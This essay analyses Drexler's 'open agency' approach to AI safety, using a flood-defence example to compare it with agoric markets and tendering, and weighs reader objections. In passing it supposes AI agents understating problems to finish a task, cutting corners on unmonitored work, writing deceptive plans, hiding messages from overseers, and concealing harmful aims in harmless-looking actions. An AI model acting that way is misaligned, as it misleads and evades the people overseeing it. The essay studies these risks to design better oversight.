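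*Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) discusses systems in which one model directs specialised agents, and Drexler remarks that being a generalist becomes a specialised role. The coordinator matters more here than in his 2023 post. An orchestrating model fits well with open agency as long as it only assigns the steps of a plan that people have chosen.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a longtime reader, calls a deep rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of Drexler's perspective. This rejection is prominent in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where Drexler looks back over his newsletter's first two years and describes intelligence as a resource, not an entity. He compares open agency to institutions that undertake ambitious projects, where planning teams produce alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operational units do limited jobs and monitors report problems.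 People sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, although nobody involved understood every part of the project.

Drexler also claims in this essay that the industry has moved in the direction he described, with the best results increasingly coming from systems with several components. This is better evidence for the division of labour than for open agency, because a company can build a product from ten models without letting people choose between plans or letting an independent critic see them.

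### What the 2019 report already contained

Drexler's report on AI services already described most of the parts of the open agency model, including competing proposers and critics, advisers that offered several options with the costs and risks of each, and engineering design split into separate tasks. The 2023 model arranges these parts in one sequence, extends it to include carrying out the plan, and uses generative models for the planning.

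Drexler doesn't claim that the pattern is original. He writes in *Role Architectures* that every large-scale effort has involved people in roles much like these, and in a footnote to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that the idea is so general and intuitive that it shouldn't need a name. He gives human organisation as the precedent in both essays. Neither essay mentions agoric systems or prices, and nor do the 2023 post and the later retrospective. This makes direct borrowing from the agoric papers less likely for the open agency than for the services model as a whole.

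### A flood defence planned by an open agency

A river floods a town of 2,000 homes about once every 20 years. The town council wants to reduce this to once in 100 years, and can spend £40 million over five years. It puts these requirements into a prompt, along with maps, river records and two plans it has rejected.

Six planning models write five plans each. One critic then runs each of the 30 plans through a simulation of the river, another checks the costs against similar projects, and a third looks for legal obstacles. The critics advise against 27 plans, mostly because of cost, and give the council a short report on the other three.

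| Plan | Cost | Yearly chance of a flood | What the critics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher river walls | £24 million | 1 in 100 | The walls would send more water to a village of 300 homes downstream |
| Storing floodwater on farmland upstream | £36 million | 1 in 100 | Several landowners would have to agree |
| Barriers and pumps for each house | £14 million | 1 in 40 | The pumps would stop in a power cut |

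The council hadn't thought about the village. It could choose the walls and compensate the villagers, or ask for new plans that leave them no worse off. It decides to store the water on farmland.

Different agents now take on limited jobs. The first has six weeks and £200,000 to survey the ground for an embankment, and can hire drilling crews but can't buy land. Another will negotiate with the landowners, up to a price the council has set. A third will schedule the building work, but only after the council has seen the survey.

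The drilling crews find peat under a third of the route. A monitoring system, which had no part in the survey or the plan, estimates that the embankment will now cost £43 million. The planning models propose a shorter route, a smaller storage area with modest walls, or giving up the project. The council has spent £200,000 when it chooses again.

A single agent might also have done all this, perhaps faster. But if the council judged that agent by whether it finished the embankment, the agent would have some reason to understate the problem with the peat. In the open agency, the monitor's score doesn't depend on whether the embankment goes ahead.

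### The same decision in an agoric market

Miller and Drexler wrote about sharing computers, but their principles suggest how a market would handle flood protection. Builders would offer protection for a fee, and a business agent would look for the best offer for each household.

If a flood does £20,000 of damage to an average home, the improvement from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 is worth

(1/20 − 1/100) × £20,000 = £800 a year

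to each household. Spread over 30 years, and ignoring interest, the walls cost £800,000 a year, or £400 per home. The farmland plan costs £1.2 million a year, or £600 per home. Both are worth buying, and the business agents choose the walls because they are cheaper.

The result changes if the villagers downstream own a right to be free of extra floodwater. The walls would cause an average of £1,500 a year in damage to each of their 300 homes, or £450,000 a year in total. The builder would have to pay at least that much for their consent, which brings the price of the walls to £625 per home. The farmland plan is now cheaper, so the market result matches the council's decision without anyone weighing the town against the village. Without that right, the market result is the walls, and the villagers bear the damage.

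The market is also a good way to find out which fields to flood. Each landowner names a price, and a farmer with a valuable orchard will ask for more than a farmer with rough pasture. A planning model would have to estimate the land's value from records that may be out of date.

Paying for the project is harder. The embankment protects every home in the town, including those whose owners refuse to contribute. If 600 households refuse, the other 1,400 would have to pay about £857 each for the farmland plan, which is more than the £800 it is worth to each of them. They would then refuse too, and nobody would build anything. Miller and Drexler proposed solving a similar problem with rarely used software by charging free riders extra when they eventually used it. That wouldn't work here because the town can't withhold the embankment's protection from a house that hasn't paid, so it would need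 a body with the power to collect the money, such as a council.

### An invitation to tender

The open agency therefore looks more like a council inviting tenders than like a market. The council publishes its requirements, firms submit competing offers, advisers compare them, and the council chooses one and sets a budget and deadlines. The council is the only principal, meaning the body for whom the others act. In the agoric market, by contrast, each household had its own agent and money, and the outcome depended on thousands of separate payments.

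Payment is the other main difference. An agoric object has to earn money or lose its memory and processor time. The planning models in an open agency don't need an income, and a model whose plan is rejected can still write another. The council has to pay for computing, but Drexler's proposal doesn't depend on the planners receiving any of that money.

One commenter on the 2023 post compared the model with the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials have fixed areas of competence, hold a place in a hierarchy and keep written records. Bureaucracy fits the model's monitoring and division of authority better than tendering does, because a supplier is normally outside the buyer's organisation. But the comparison leaves out the competition between proposals, which is central to Drexler's model, so an open agency is perhaps best described as a bureaucracy that puts most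 of its decisions out to tender.

The comparison with tendering is useful partly because people know how tenders go wrong. A firm may win the work with an unrealistically low bid and raise its price later. Drexler's design removes much of the motive for this, because the system that writes a plan normally doesn't carry it out and so gains no work by winning. A weaker version of the problem remains. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler observes that people keep and spread AI systems that produce appealing results, much as they spread tobacco as well as corn. If the council keeps using the planning models whose plans it likes, after several years it may have models that are good at writing likeable plans.

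The agents that carry out the work are closer to ordinary contractors, because they compete on cost and reliability. A commenter on the 2023 post worried that systems in an agency would face great pressure to obtain larger budgets. An agent that has to be reliable does have a reason to ask for more money than it needs. But competition to stay on budget also gives it a reason to cut corners on work that isn't monitored. Human contractors face both temptations, and inspecting the work helps with both.

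If all six planning models are copies of one model, the council is like a buyer who receives six offers from subsidiaries of the same company. But losing bids cost AI systems much less than they cost firms, which can spend months on a large tender. Another commenter guessed that the whole method would multiply the computing needed by 10 to 20. That would be a small expense for a £36 million embankment.

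Prices provide a common measure for comparing different kinds of projects, which a principal choosing between plans still lacks. The council can compare three flood defences, but it may have no good way to compare any of them with a new school. A commenter raised this problem about companies, asking how an open agency would know which projects deserve a share of the budget. Drexler's post gives no rule for deciding this. The planning models could also propose ways to divide the budget, but departments would have the same reason to exaggerate as teams that rate their own urgency for a scheduler.

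Tendering describes how a single agency works internally, but a society could have thousands of agencies with different principals. They could buy land, computing and survey work from one another at market prices. Each would resemble one of the centrally directed islands that Miller and Drexler expected in a largely market-based system. Drexler's essays neither propose this nor rule it out.

### Objections from readers

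Another commenter thought the comparison between agents and agencies was unfair, because developers could give a unitary agent a budget and a deadline and make it write out its plans. The commenter added that any advanced AI will probably have several components, so the two designs may be much the same. Drexler's reply to people who would use one model for everything applies here too: if the model can fill all the roles, there is little reason to give up the safety that separate roles provide.

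The objection is right that the table compares a badly designed agent with a well-designed agency. A budget and a written plan would make the agent considerably safer. But an agent that writes its own plan, spends the budget and reports on the results can still mislead people at each stage. If developers added an independent auditor and asked people to approve the plan, they would have built most of an open agency. The important difference is whether the system with a stake in a plan's success also controls the information people use to judge it.

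The same commenter doubted that an agency's goals would be easy to change. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts and can be very hard to redirect. Drexler answers that planning models take their goals from prompts and that good plans include provisions for revising them. This is convincing for the models, since a system that stops after delivering its plan has no continuing role to protect, but it is less convincing for the agency as a whole. By the third year of the embankment project, the builders, the landowners and the council's own staff may all have reasons to keep going, whatever the monitors report.

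A plan that people can read may also hide its purpose. The commenter argued that developers couldn't trust a plan without examining what happened inside the model while it wrote the plan, because the plan might be deceptive, and that this was as true of an agency as of an agent. A reader of *Role Architectures* similarly argued that AI systems talking to each other in ordinary language would learn to hide messages in it.

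Drexler agreed that people may not understand a message even when it is in ordinary language. Other AI systems might be able to explain it, but he thought it unwise to rely on this. He was willing to let planning models communicate in ways that nobody can read, since even human engineers can't design things in words alone. But the plan itself has to specify concrete actions for other systems to take, and critics can prefer plans whose explanations survive scrutiny.

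This works when the planned actions are themselves harmful. If a plan includes a wall that would flood the village, a simulation will show the flooding whether or not the planner intended it. This kind of review works less well when each action is harmless by itself. The plan for the farmland might specify remotely controlled sluice gates from a particular company, possibly for ordinary reasons. To catch the risk that someone would later use those controls to flood the town, the critics would have to check who could operate the gates as well as whether they worked. An agency can add a security critic, but only if somebody recognizes the need for one.

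Other readers asked what the model adds to an existing organisation that starts using AI tools. Programmers already had AI coding tools, and companies were adopting them without any theory of open agency. Drexler largely accepts that the two are similar. His 2023 post gives the example of travel planning, in which a system suggests trips, the traveller chooses one, and the limited task that remains is to make the reservations. He wrote that people often use AI in this way already, and that "the pattern scales."

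The model does add some advice about which divisions to keep. As AI tools improve, an organisation may find it convenient to let the system that wrote a plan also choose the contractors, approve their invoices and write the progress reports. Each step saves time, but the organisation could end up with a unitary agent without ever deciding to build one. Drexler's model gives it a reason to keep these tasks separate. The pattern may not scale to systems far more capable than people. Travel planning is weak evidence that it does, because a traveller can tell whether a holiday was good.

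### Whether people would really choose

Human choice seems the part of the model most likely to fail as AI systems improve. Waiting for people to decide could delay everything else, or people could end up just approving decisions that the systems have in effect already made.

One commenter argued on mathematical grounds that choosing gives people little influence. Picking one plan out of *n* conveys at most

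log₂ *n* bits

of information about what the person wants. A choice among eight plans conveys 3 bits. Even if people could somehow read four billion plans, their choice would convey about 32 bits, while the plan itself might contain thousands of bytes (a byte is 8 bits). The commenter suggested showing people two plans at a time and improving the plans after each comparison. Each comparison conveys up to one bit, so four billion plans shown in pairs would yield two billion bits.

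The calculation is correct, but people have other ways to influence an open agency. The council's prompt contained a target, a budget, a deadline and two rejected plans, which convey far more than the choice among three finalists. The council could also have sent all the plans back with comments, and it did revise the plan after the survey. The argument is a good reason for people to spend more time on the prompt and the revisions, and less on ranking finished proposals.

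Delay depends on how many decisions people try to make. If the embankment project produces 400 decisions a week and an official spends 10 minutes on each, the work takes about 67 hours. If the official sees only the 12 that involve more than £100,000 or affect somebody's home, it takes two hours. Some decisions can't wait for an official, such as opening a sluice gate at three in the morning. The council can choose the rule for the gate in advance and leave its operation to a fast, narrow system. Drexler accepts unitary agents for this kind of task.

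Rules set in advance help less against an intelligent opponent. A commenter thought that open agencies would be too slow to defeat a hostile AGI, particularly one operating without human involvement. Drexler had answered a similar worry in another discussion by proposing to use AI systems for limited jobs in design, planning and simulated attacks, and so build strong defences before a hostile system appeared. The defenders would move first and could draw on far greater resources, so a later attacker's plans would have little effect. Under this approach, slow decisions during an attack are acceptable only if people have already made the important ones, and governments must agree to prepare for a threat they haven't yet seen.

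If the council's approval became a formality, that would be harder to notice than a delay. If the advisers' first 99 recommendations all turn out well, a busy council may approve the hundredth without reading it. Drexler's main protection is competition between advisers. When one recommends the walls and another the farmland, the council has to choose, and the disagreement shows it the main question, which is how much the village counts. This protection fails when the advisers share errors and agree when they shouldn't.

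The council could test its members with planted flaws, as developers can test critics, and pay for occasional checks that don't rely on the same models. Both take time, and a council under pressure to move quickly will be tempted to drop them first.

The risk is greater for plans that no person could assess even with plenty of time. Councillors can understand that a wall pushes water downstream, but they may not be able to follow a plan for a whole river system with thousands of gates that respond to one another. They can still decide who should bear the risk of flooding and how much to spend, because these are questions about what they want. But if they can't tell whether the plan does what they asked, they have to trust the advisers, so their choice is only as good as the advisers.
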